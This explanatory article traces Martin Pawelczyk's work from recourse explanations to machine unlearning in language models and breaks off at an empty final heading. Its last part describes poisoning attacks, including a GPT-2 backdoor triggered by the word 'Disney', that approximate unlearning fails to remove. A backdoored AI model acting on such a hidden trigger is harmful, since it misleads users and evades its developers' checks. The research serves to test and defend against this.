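# Martin Pawelczyk on the limits of machine unlearning in language models

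## Pawelczyk's path from explaining decisions to deleting data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or its behaviour, so that it acts as if it had never been trained on certain data. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), a paper on removing poisoned data, Cao and Yang first proposed the idea in 2015. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. A person in the European Union can ask a company to delete their records, but it is not obvious what the company should then do about a model already trained on them.

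Martin Pawelczyk is a computer scientist whose work on machine unlearning focuses on language models. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) proposed a way to imitate forgetting through the prompt alone. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that common unlearning methods leave the effects of corrupted data in the model.

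Pawelczyk came to computer science from economics and statistics. His CV at the University of Vienna lists degrees from Cologne, Edinburgh and the London School of Economics, followed by a doctorate at Tübingen from 2018 to 2023 under Gjergji Kasneci. From 2023 to 2025 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, advised by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel. Since February 2026 he has held a tenure-track professorship in Responsible Computing at Vienna, though on his own page he gives his title as Assistant Professor for Responsible AI. He now works largely on data curation, the choice of what data a model learns from.

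### Advice for a refused applicant

Deletion was not where he started. His doctoral work was mostly about what to tell a person when an automated decision goes against them.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, describe a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree whom a bank's model has refused credit. She has $5,000 of credit card debt and $200 in savings. The model would have approved her if she had owed $3,500 and saved $600. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which facts about her would have changed the outcome had they been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations because a modern model can contain millions of interacting variables, which no bank could usefully explain to a customer.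 A counterfactual leaves these out and still gives her something to act on. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, define the field as providing explanations and recommendations to people whom automated systems have treated unfavourably.

A standard recourse method looks for a change δ to the applicant's record x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

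(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ · d(x, x + δ)

Here f is the model's score, s is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between the new record and the old one. The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to keeping that distance short. The method may not change some entries, such as age.

A change that would reverse the model's decision can still be impractical advice. The same applicant might be told to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and cut her loans elsewhere from five to two, but hardly anyone like her has such a record. In 2020, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci presented a method at a conference that tries to rule out such advice by learning what real records look like. A neural network compresses each record into a short code. The method shifts her code slightly, expands it back into a full record, checks whether the model now approves, and widens the search if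 it does not. On two credit data sets, the resulting suggestions were more typical of real customers than those of rival methods, though they tended to require larger changes.

By then there were many methods and no common way to compare them. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, put 11 of them into one software library and ran them on three data sets. They used the same measures for each method, including the size of the change, the share of suggestions that worked and the number of needless changes. No method performed best on everything.

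### When other people's data disappear

Recourse methods of this period generally assumed that the model would not change. Suppose the applicant spends a year reducing her debt to $3,500 and raising her savings to $600, just as the bank told her to. Meanwhile, a few other customers have the bank delete their data, and the bank refits its model without it. When she reapplies, the bank rejects her based on the new model.

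Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, defined two measures of how severely deleting data could undermine earlier advice. Outcome instability is how much the deletion changes the model's score for a person who has followed the old advice. Action instability is the distance between the old advice and the advice needed for the updated model.

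For a linear model, one can write down exactly how far the weights w move when training example i goes:

w − w₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

X holds all the training records, and xᵢ is the deleted one. The residual rᵢ is the model's error on that record, and the leverage hᵢᵢ measures how unusual it is. Outcome instability is at most the largest change in the model's weights from deleting one record, multiplied by the length of the applicant's new record. So the most worrying deletions are of records from unusual people whom the model fits badly.

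The main experiments used two data sets, a survey of 21,790 law students to predict first-year grades and data on home-equity credit lines to predict repayment. Anyone who scored below the median counted as needing recourse, and advice failed if someone who had followed it fell back below the median under the updated model. To find the most damaging deletions, the team removed each training example in turn, recalculated the model, and counted how many pieces of advice failed. They left out the example whose removal caused the most failures and repeated the search on the rest, up to 14 deletions.

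With a linear model, five deletions were enough to invalidate as much as 95% of the advice. With a kernel model, which mathematically approximates a very wide neural network, it took about nine. The paper is inconsistent, since its abstract gives the 95% figure for two deletions and its list of contributions gives it for one. Five and nine accompany the plotted results, so they are safer to quote.

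These results describe a worst case. Random deletions did much less damage, and ordinary customers who ask for deletion do not know whose records matter most to everyone else. The software that produced the advice also stopped searching once it found a change that reached the target. This tends to leave people close to the boundary, where a small change in the model can undo their efforts. A lender could presumably reduce the failures by telling applicants to aim higher, but applicants would then have to do more. Leaving the 15 most critical records out of training from the start lowered the failure rate only slightly, by at most 6 percentage points. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, later developed explanations that provably withstand worst-case deletions at bounded cost, for linear models and some non-linear ones.

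In the 2022 paper, the team could take deletion itself for granted. A linear or kernel model has a formula for its weights, so they could drop five records and compute the new model directly. For ordinary neural networks, they had to approximate this step during the search because retraining for every candidate deletion took too much computation. Retraining a large language model even once takes a great deal of computation, so researchers also have to study whether a less demanding procedure really removes the data.

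### What counts as unlearning

The forget set is the group of training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Retraining means training a new model from scratch on only the retain set. Because the new model was not trained on the forget set, retraining is the standard for judging any other unlearning procedure.

Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and an unlearned model cannot be expected to match a particular retrained model weight for weight. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore state the goal in *In-Context Unlearning* in terms of distributions. Over many runs, unlearning should produce a distribution of models close to the one that retraining would produce.

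People want to remove training data from models for at least three reasons. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let individuals request deletion of their data. Language models can reproduce training text nearly word for word, so a copyright holder may demand that a work be removed. A developer may also regret having used some material, either because it taught the model something harmful or because somebody had tampered with it.

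Retraining would satisfy a request to delete any known set of examples, but a small request takes almost as much computation as a large one. To remove one customer's record, a developer must retrain the model on all the remaining data, and may have to do it again the next week for another customer. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters.

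Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. It modifies the trained model to approximate the result of retraining, usually without a proof that it does. The simplest example is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. Other methods train the model further on the retain set, or combine the two.

### Checking whether the data are gone

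Pawelczyk and colleagues explain in the poisoning paper that the model's error on the forget set should match that of a model retrained without that data, so a high error does not by itself show that such a method worked. If a developer deletes every picture of a ship from an image collection, a retrained model should fail on ships. But if the developer deletes a random handful of pictures, a retrained model should still get most of them right, because it has seen plenty of similar ones.

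Researchers have mostly turned to membership inference attacks instead. These attacks use a model's behaviour to guess whether an example was in its training data. In the simplest version, the tester flags every example on which the model's error is at or below a chosen threshold, since models tend to do better on examples they trained on.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 examples that a model has supposedly forgotten and 1,000 comparable ones that it never saw. The tester sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 10 of the unseen examples, a false-alarm rate of 1%, and then counts how many of the forgotten examples the attack flags. After perfect unlearning the two groups look alike, so this count should also be about 10, give or take a few by chance. If the attack flags 200, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 20%, and the model still retains clear traces of what it was supposed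 to forget.

Average accuracy can hide a serious leak, which is why the limit on false alarms is so strict. Suppose the attack catches 50 forgotten examples alongside its 10 false alarms. It is then right on only 52% of the 2,000 examples, barely better than a coin flip. But 50 of the 60 examples it flagged really were in the training data, so the attack has exposed those 50 people.

Pawelczyk had met almost exactly this situation in his earlier field. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) showed that advice to a refused applicant can reveal whether her record helped train the model. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the examples it uses, so an unusually long distance between a person's record and the recommended one suggests that the person's record was used in training. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best attack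 detected about 5% of training members on the home-equity data. On the other two real data sets, on income and hospital readmission, it detected roughly 0.8% to 1.6%, which is close to guessing. The leak was largest for advice from Pawelczyk's own 2020 method. There, a short distance suggested membership instead of a long one, possibly because networks that generate realistic records tend to stay close to the ones they learned from.

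A detection rate near 1% is necessary for good unlearning but does not prove it, because a stronger attack might succeed. A method can also push the error on forgotten examples so high that they stand out, and an attack that flags only low errors would miss them. Perfect unlearning requires the two groups to be indistinguishable at every threshold. Even then, as Pawelczyk and colleagues point out in the poisoning paper, the data may have left traces elsewhere in the model's behaviour that a test on the examples themselves would miss.

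### Data, knowledge and capabilities

All of these definitions concern data, meaning particular examples that somebody can list. Much of the public interest in unlearning, however, is in making a model lose knowledge, such as the recipe for a toxin, or a capability, such as breaking into computer systems.

The difference matters because a method can achieve one goal and fail at another. If a toxin recipe appears on forty web pages in the training data and a developer retrains without one of them, the retraining completely removes that page's data. The new model may still give the recipe, because thirty-nine copies remain. To remove the knowledge, the developer would have to find every page that contains the recipe, and perhaps also the chemistry texts from which a capable model could work it out. Conversely, a model trained to withhold the recipe may keep measurable traces of all forty pages.

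Capabilities are even harder to unlearn. A model's skill at breaking into computer systems draws on a lot of ordinary programming text, most of it harmless and much of it needed for other things. Nobody can specify the forget set for such a skill, so developers have no model retrained without that data to compare against. They can only test what the model can still do and how easily someone could restore the skill.

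## Making a model act as if it had forgotten, through the prompt alone

Gradient ascent changes a model's weights, but many organisations use language models that another company hosts, so they can only send text and read the replies. In October 2023, Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed in-context unlearning for this situation. The method places relabelled forget-set examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

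The method builds on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. If examples in a prompt can add to what a model learned in training, they might also counteract some of it.

### Building the prompt

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained an existing one further, to label film reviews as positive or negative. One training review reads "A dull film without a single idea", with the label "negative", and its author asks for deletion. The method then builds each prompt in three steps:

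1. Write out the review to be forgotten, with its label changed to "positive".
2. Add two to six other training reviews with their correct labels.
3. Add the review that the model should now classify.

With four correct examples, a full prompt could look like this:

```
A dull film without a single idea. positive
A warm and very funny debut. positive
The plot never gets going. negative
Beautifully shot and well acted. positive
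Two hours I will never get back. negative
A dull film without a single idea.
```

The model completes the last line with a label. Here the query is the forgotten review itself, because traces of training should be easiest to find there.

The false label in the first line is meant to lower the model's confidence in "negative", not to make it answer "positive". A model that had never seen this review would probably still call it negative, but with less confidence. If the trained model gives "negative" a probability of 98%, and a model retrained without the review would give it 90%, the false label should bring the 98% down to about 90%.

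A false label alone tends to lower the probability of the correct label too much. If it drops to 60%, the model is less confident than one that never saw the review, which also reveals that the review was in the training data. The model may start to mislabel other reviews too. The method needs the correctly labelled examples because they offset part of the false label's effect.

### Testing against models that never saw the data

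To check whether the model's confidence is at the right level, a tester needs to know what it would have been without training on the example. This level varies between examples, since any competent model recognises a plainly hostile review but may misread a sarcastic one it has not trained on. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore built LiRA-Forget, a test that uses a separate standard for each forget set. They adapted it from LiRA, a membership inference attack by Carlini and colleagues.

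The tester receives a model f and has to choose between two hypotheses:

- H₀: f comes from training without the forget set.
- H₁: f comes from training with the forget set and then unlearning it.

A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, states that the best test at any given false-alarm rate uses the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under the two hypotheses. Whole models are too large to compare in this way, so LiRA-Forget looks only at the model's error ℓ on the forget set S_f:

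Λ = ∏ p_U(ℓ(f(x), y)) / ∏ p_R(ℓ(f(x), y))

Both products run over the examples (x, y) in S_f. The function p_U gives the probability of an error of that size among unlearned models, and p_R gives it among models that never trained on the forget set. If the ratio is high enough, the tester concludes that f was once trained on the forget set. After perfect unlearning the two distributions are the same, so the ratio is always 1 and the tester can only guess.

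In practice, the team replaced the raw error with a confidence score, which is the log probability of the correct label minus the log of the combined probability of every other word in the vocabulary.

They estimated the two distributions with shadow models, which are extra models trained only to compare how models behave with and without certain data. They fine-tuned ten on random subsets of the data, chosen so that each forget set was in five subsets and missing from the other five. They applied unlearning to the five models trained on the forget set, but not to the other five. Then they recorded the confidence scores and fitted a bell curve to each group's scores.

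Five values are very few for fitting a bell curve, and an estimate of its spread from them is typically off by about a third. A false-alarm rate of 1% depends on the far tail of the curve, more than two standard deviations from the centre, where five values give almost no direct evidence. The team could still count false alarms over thousands of examples, so the overall rate may be about right. But errors in the individual curves weaken the test, which makes any unlearning method look better. A detection rate near 1% could therefore reflect good unlearning, a weak test, or both.

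More shadow models would help, but training them takes more computation, and the main experiments already took about 1,800 GPU hours. The paper lists tests that need less computation among its open problems. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) cites the basic approach among the rigorous procedures for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one.

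### Results on the models of 2023

The team used Bloom, an open multilingual model, in four sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and Llama-2 with 7 billion. These models were small even by the standards of the time. For each data set, the team fine-tuned on 25,000 examples and then tested requests to delete 1, 5, 10 or 20 of them. Most of the tasks involved classifying film and Amazon reviews or sorting news articles by topic. They compared their method with gradient ascent, which they describe as the only available baseline for unlearning in language models.

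On the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom, in-context unlearning gave a lower detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons, by the paper's count. With 5 or 10 deletions, gradient ascent left the examples easier to detect than if the team had done nothing. The paper reports the best of several settings for each method, so a developer who has to choose a setting in advance might do worse.

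Gradient ascent was more accurate on new examples than in-context unlearning when only a few examples had to be deleted. The gap narrowed at 10 deletions, and at 20 the accuracy of gradient ascent dropped sharply while in-context unlearning stayed about as accurate as before. Gradient ascent also needed far more memory. On Llama-2, a single deletion took about 65 GB, compared with 30 GB for in-context unlearning.

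Results were less favourable on SQuAD, a question-answering data set, where the method replaces the answer to a forgotten question with a random answer from elsewhere in the data. With five deletions, the detection rate fell from 0.0241 to 0.0183 and accuracy from 72.0% to 68.7%. With ten, the detection rate fell from 0.0247 to 0.0140, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. Guessing gives a detection rate of 0.01, so the test could detect few of these examples even before unlearning. With ten deletions, the method removed almost three quarters of the small excess over guessing, but few developers would accept a loss of nearly 12 percentage points of accuracy to forget ten records.

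The team also tested variations of the prompt when removing one film review. When they left the forgotten review's label unchanged, its traces remained easier to detect. When they replaced the review with a random training review and a false label, the method did much worse at false-alarm rates of 1% and below. So the prompt has to contradict the particular review being forgotten. Including too few correct examples also made the method worse. With only two, the test for traces scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.58 for a model without any unlearning.

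### Is the influence really gone?

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the method "reliably removes the influence of training points". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that, with the right prompt, the model's confidence on the forgotten examples resembles that of a model that never saw them.

Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, put the difference in one line of notation:

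π_u(y | x) = π_o(y | c ⊕ x)

The left side is the probability that the supposedly unlearned model gives answer y to query x. The right side is the original model's probability of giving the same answer when the context c precedes the query. Removing c restores the original model exactly. They write that forgetting is "a property of the session rather than of the model". Anyone who obtains the weights, or finds a way to query the model without the prompt, recovers everything the model appeared to have forgotten.

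The prompt must also contain the data it is meant to erase. The 2023 paper illustrates the method with a made-up record of a woman called Alice, including her net worth and zip code. The company would have to keep this record to make the model act as if it had forgotten her, which is hard to reconcile with a privacy law that lets her demand erasure. The paper acknowledges that this also creates a new risk, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's outputs.

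Each deletion also makes the prompt longer. On Llama-2, a query took 0.42 seconds with one deletion and 1.64 seconds with twenty. After gradient ascent, a query took 0.40 seconds, since that method changes the model once and adds nothing to the prompt. A company with thousands of deletion requests could not fit them all in the prompt.

Pawelczyk and colleagues present the method as a temporary patch for a model until its developer can update it or deploy a retrained version. They also say that the current prompt design cannot handle large requests, that improving accuracy on question answering will require better prompts, and that nobody yet knows how to use or evaluate the method for open-ended writing. The method is a reasonable stopgap for making a classifier act as if it had forgotten a few records.

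Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term "unlearning" for deletion that approximately matches retraining. They would not apply it to in-context unlearning, which they class with external filters because the weights stay the same. But their definition allows a tester to measure closeness to retraining in a model's behaviour, and LiRA-Forget does this, at least for the forgotten examples. A filter that only refuses to answer is not designed to match a retrained model. The stronger objection to in-context unlearning is that the match holds only while the prompt is in place, and that the experiments compared little of the model's other behaviour with that of a retrained model.

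### Wrong answers and lost knowledge

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) object in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* that the method makes a model give wrong answers, which they do not regard as forgetting. They add that the experiments mainly test text classification rather than knowledge.

The complaint about wrong answers is only partly fair. Under the retraining standard, a wrong answer doesn't by itself show whether unlearning succeeded. The review prompt is meant to bring the model's confidence to that of a retrained model, and it fails if it overshoots. The complaint is stronger for question answering, where the prompt supplies a false answer that the model may simply repeat.

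Takashiro and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to reply "forgot" when asked about information enclosed by a pair of markers in the prompt. If the markers enclose the word "Paris", for example, the model should give that reply when a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, but answer unrelated questions as usual.

On questions about real authors, their Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters replied "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, while Pawelczyk's in-context unlearning scored zero. The zero means little because the measure counted only the literal word "forgot", which in-context unlearning does not try to produce. The scores on questions the models should still answer are more informative. In-context unlearning got 65% of these right on the smaller Llama-2, 90% on the 13-billion-parameter version, and only 5% on Mistral, which also has 7 billion parameters. The new method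 got 80%, 80% and 75% on the same models. The effect of a relabelling prompt can therefore vary widely from one model to another.

Having a model answer "forgot" moves further from the retraining standard, because a model that had never seen the fact would have no reason to say that. It does not remove the fact either. When the team examined the layers of their fine-tuned models, they found the correct answer from the middle layers almost to the end, with only the last layer switching to "forgot". They concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

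Their point about knowledge is valid. Learning that a review is negative is different from learning a fact about a person, so the review experiments cannot show whether a model has lost a fact. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of listed examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour behind them. By these definitions, Pawelczyk's method is an attempt at untraining.

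### What later methods kept

The method did poorly when later researchers tried it on knowledge. Turani, Parraga and colleagues tested it in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never encountered them. On a measure of how far a model has forgotten the true answers, in-context unlearning scored between 0.00 and 0.09 in every test, about the same as no unlearning. The smallest TOFU request covers 40 question-and-answer pairs, twice the largest request in the 2023 experiments, so the size of the requests may explain some of the failure.

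Turani and colleagues also leave the weights alone, but they intervene inside the model. A small separate program compares each query with topics from the forget set. If the query is similar to one of them, the method turns the model's internal activations away from the direction associated with that topic. Other queries pass through unchanged. The method scored at least 0.53 on every Llama model they tried, with almost no loss of general ability. A statistical test could not distinguish the smallest Llama's answers from those of a model never trained on those authors when 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, but it could at 5%. The team acknowledges that the forgotten content stays in the weights.

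*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) keeps the prompt but removes the personal data from it. Pan and Wang group the forget set by topic and have a language model write one refusal rule for each group. They can then discard the original examples. For each query, the system retrieves only the few closest rules, so the prompt does not grow with every deletion request. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the rules lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the biology questions from 79.6% to 28.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

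Pan and Wang's approach solves two practical problems of the 2023 method by Pawelczyk and colleagues, but it abandons that method's goal of matching a retrained model's confidence and aims for a refusal instead. Pan and Wang say that the knowledge remains in the weights and that their rules suppress it.

Others have studied models that users can reach only through a hosted service. In *CBD*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) use two small models to judge whether a query concerns the forget set. If it does, one of the small models answers instead of the main model. That small model never trained on the forget set, so it is less likely to reproduce the data, though it may have learned related knowledge elsewhere. This protects the data only if every query passes through the system. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes unlearning as access control. Its detector monitors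 the model's internal features and intervenes when a response is about to expose the targeted knowledge.

These methods generally preserve a model's other abilities better than changing the weights does, but *K-Bench* (2026) notes that they may suppress an answer while leaving the underlying representation intact. Prenkaj and colleagues make a stronger claim for their own method, which trains small gates to shut off selected neurons when a query touches the forgotten topic. On adversarial questions about real people, it scored 0.052 for recalling the forgotten material, compared with 0.250 for the best rival, and they write that the knowledge is "gone". They also point out that deleting the gates restores the original model exactly. The gates are harder for an ordinary user to get around than a prompt, but anyone who has the weights can remove them.

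The 2023 paper does not address how a company can show a customer that it has honoured her request. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) take up this question in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They compare the probabilities that the original model and an unlearned one assign to the same text. If the two differ clearly on her data and hardly at all on everyone else's, the company has some evidence that it did what she asked. If the difference on her data is too small, they train the unlearned model further to widen it. A large gap shows that the company acted on her data, but not that the result matches retraining.

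Their system drafts each reply with the original model and rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability. It then tries again without the rejected words. The company therefore has to keep running the model it trained on the deleted data.

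## Using poisoned data to test whether unlearning works

The shadow models behind LiRA-Forget gave only a rough standard for judging in-context unlearning. In June 2024, Pawelczyk, Neel and four co-authors published a different kind of test. They added something with an easily measured effect on the model to the training data, used an unlearning method to try to remove it, and measured the effect again. They presented the study at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in April 2025.

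Data poisoning means altering a small part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves or carries a hidden trace. Researchers often cite the removal of such data as a use for unlearning, so the test also checks a practical promise. It has four steps, which the team took from earlier work by Sommer and colleagues:

1. Poison a small share of the training data.
2. Train a model on all the data and measure the effect of the poison.
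3. Give the unlearning method every poisoned example as its forget set.
4. Measure the effect again.

If unlearning works, the last measurement should match the same measurement on a model retrained without the poisoned examples. The third step gives each method the full list of poisoned examples. This makes the test easier than many real cases, because a developer who discovers an attack will often know only some of them.

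### Four kinds of poison

A targeted attack makes an image classifier get a few particular pictures wrong while it handles the rest normally. A backdoor attack makes a model err when its input contains a trigger. In this study the trigger was the word "Disney", and the poisoned language model misclassified film reviews that contained it. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything.

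These attacks are awkward to use as tests, because an attack has to succeed before anyone can check whether unlearning undoes it. The targeted attack failed on 71.2% of the pictures the team aimed it at, so those pictures can't be used to test unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore added Gaussian poisoning, which doesn't noticeably harm the model and is meant only to leave a trace that a tester can find.

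### Measuring a trace of random noise

The tester picks some training images at random, adds faint noise to each, and keeps a record of the noise:

x_poison = x_base + ξ, where ξ ~ N(0, ε²I)

An image in these experiments is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number gets its own random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and ξ is the list of those draws. The label stays the same. The noise has no pattern that could help or mislead the model, so accuracy hardly changes. But training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the noisy image, which leaves a little of that particular noise in the weights.

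To look for it, the tester goes back to the clean image and computes the gradient g of the model's error with respect to the image. This is another list of 3,072 numbers, which gives the rate at which the error would rise if one increased each entry of the image slightly. The score for the image is the normalised inner product of gradient and noise:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

The angle brackets mean the tester multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of ξ and adds the products. Dividing this sum by ε and by the length of the gradient, ‖g‖, puts the values for all images on the same scale.

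If the model never trained on the noisy image, g does not depend on ξ. Each entry of g is then multiplied by noise that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products average out to zero. Their sum has a standard deviation of ε · ‖g‖. The formula divides by this amount, so the scores of a clean model follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Training on the noisy image tends to make the scores negative. The model's error tends to fall from the clean image towards the noisy one, and the gradient points in the direction in which the error rises, so it points slightly away from the noise. The team calls the average score over all poisoned examples the Gaussian Unlearning Score. The further it is from zero, the more of the noise remains in the model.

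In the paper's own illustration, the average has a magnitude of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so unlearning removed about a third of the shift. To turn this into a detection rate, the tester sets a threshold that only 1% of a clean model's scores would pass, which lies 2.33 standard deviations from zero. If training has shifted the scores towards the threshold by μ, the share that passes it is

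detection rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. A shift of 0.346 gives a detection rate of about 2.4%, and a shift of 0.234 gives about 1.8%. With no shift the rate is 1%, as it should be after perfect unlearning.

A rate of 1.8% is only slightly above 1%, so a tester could rarely tell whether any single image had been in the training data. The average over many images is much stronger evidence. The main image experiments poisoned 750 images, and with a clean model the average of 750 scores would typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. A value of 0.234 is roughly six times that.

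Because the tester drew the noise, the scores of a clean model follow a known curve, and the Gaussian test needs neither shadow models nor a retrained model for comparison. But the tester must add the noise before training begins and must have the model's weights to compute gradients. A regulator could not use the test on a finished model that was trained without the noise, or on one that a company offers only as a hosted service.

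### Eight methods on a tenth of the budget

The team trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They also fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for ten passes through 25,000 film reviews from IMDb. Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so for the reviews the team added it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

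They tested eight approximate unlearning methods:

- **Continued training** runs ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades.
- **Noisy gradient descent** does the same but adds a little random noise to every update.
- **Gradient ascent** raises the model's error on the forget set.
- **NegGrad+** raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
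- **EUk** resets the last few layers, here three, and retrains them on the retain set while the earlier layers stay fixed.
- **CFk** trains the same last layers further on the retain set without resetting them.
- **SCRUB** trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.
- **Selective Synaptic Dampening** shrinks the weights that matter far more for the forget set than for the rest of the data.

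Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training or fine-tuning, or ten passes through the data for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this generous because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

### Passing the ordinary test

Most earlier work judged unlearning with an ordinary membership inference attack that applies one error threshold to every example. Most methods did well when the team ran such an attack on their unlearned models, but the Gaussian test showed that none had fully removed the forget set.

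The curves for noisy gradient descent on ResNet-18 help explain the difference. At low false-alarm rates, the ordinary attack did no better than guessing, so it could not reliably pick out training examples in the first place. An auditor relying on this attack would have approved methods that left clear traces.

The comparison used the ordinary attack rather than LiRA-Forget, which sets a separate standard for each forget set. It is therefore no evidence that LiRA-Forget would have missed the same traces, though LiRA-Forget would have needed much more computation to find them.

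### Results for Gaussian poisons

With 1.5% of the images poisoned, the team measured the following on ResNet-18:

| Method | Accuracy on new images | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not shown | 2.8% |
| Continued training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |
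| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% (by definition) |

Continued training produced a model as accurate as a retrained one but left the trace of the poisoned data unchanged, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have considered it a complete success. Gradient ascent removed more than half of the excess over 1%, but the model was 28 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one, which makes it useless in practice.

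Noisy gradient descent came closest to complete removal, lowering accuracy by 2.6 points while removing nearly three quarters of the excess. That is a large share, even though the paper's title describes a failure. Some of the effect still remained. By the formula above, a detection rate of 1.5% corresponds to an average shift of about 0.16, which 750 images are enough to distinguish from zero. The results were similar when the team poisoned 2% or 2.5% of the images.

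Selective Synaptic Dampening did poorly on the image model at every setting the team tried. Stronger dampening eventually reduced the model's accuracy, yet much of the forget set remained detectable. Earlier studies had found the method partly successful against other kinds of poison. The paper attributes the difference to its own attacks being more adversarial, but that is an odd explanation for Gaussian poisoning, where the noise is random and not optimised.

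The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The team reported the detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate, so perfect unlearning would give a detection rate of 10%. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned, the detection rate was only 11.87% before any unlearning. That is about 45 flagged reviews out of 375, compared with 37 or 38 for a clean model, and chance alone moves this count by about six in a single run. The team usually averaged five runs for language models, so the signal is probably real, but it is so small that good and bad methods are hard to tell apart. The detection rate was 11.67% after SCRUB and 12.13% after noisy gradient descent, which is slightly higher than with no unlearning.

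Poisoning 2.5% of the reviews gave a clearer signal of 14.32% before unlearning. Continued training left it at 14.36%. Noisy gradient descent lowered it to 11%, but accuracy dropped to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. SCRUB lowered it to 13% with a similar loss of accuracy. The paper's text describes SCRUB as doing well on these poisons, which is hard to reconcile with its removing less than a third of the excess.

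### Results for poisons that do harm

Unlearning did best against the indiscriminate attack. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, ResNet-18 classified 69.62% of new images correctly. Ten passes of continued training on clean data, a method that did nothing about the Gaussian trace, raised this to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining.

Other methods made things worse. EUk, which retrains only the last layers, lowered accuracy to 43.26%. CFk reached only 63.3% after eight passes. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ both ended at 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

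The paper is inconsistent about SCRUB. Its text describes a complete failure against indiscriminate poisons, but its table, which is more reliable, gives an accuracy of 84.17% after eight passes, about three quarters of the way from the poisoned model's accuracy to the retrained model's.

Even the successful repairs may have little practical value. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that retraining with the same budget did better than either continued training or SCRUB, so a developer might as well start again. They also placed no limit on how far the attack could alter an image, and acknowledge that such poisons may be unrealistic. A person glancing through the training data might well notice them.

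No method matched retraining against the targeted attack on images. Gradient ascent helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. The team started with 100 pictures, but the attack worked on fewer than a third of its targets, so this result rests on a much smaller sample.

The team tried six of the methods on the GPT-2 backdoor, and none removed it. After EUk, the backdoor still had a success rate of 100%, while the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews had dropped to zero. GPT-2 had to write its verdict as the next word, choosing from a vocabulary of more than 50,000 entries, and the team suspects that resetting the last layers ruined its ability to write. The paper judges removal by how many reviews with the trigger the model gets wrong, and a model that can no longer produce a sensible verdict gets all of them wrong. The 100% therefore shows that EUk broke the model, and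 only the results from the other five methods can be used as evidence that the backdoor persists. That evidence is limited, because only 58 reviews in the test set contain the trigger word.

EUk shows how poorly results carry over from one task to another. On the Gaussian-poisoned images, it kept accuracy close to retraining's but removed almost none of the trace. A developer who tested it only on those images would have expected it to be harmless on other tasks.

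### The score in other hands
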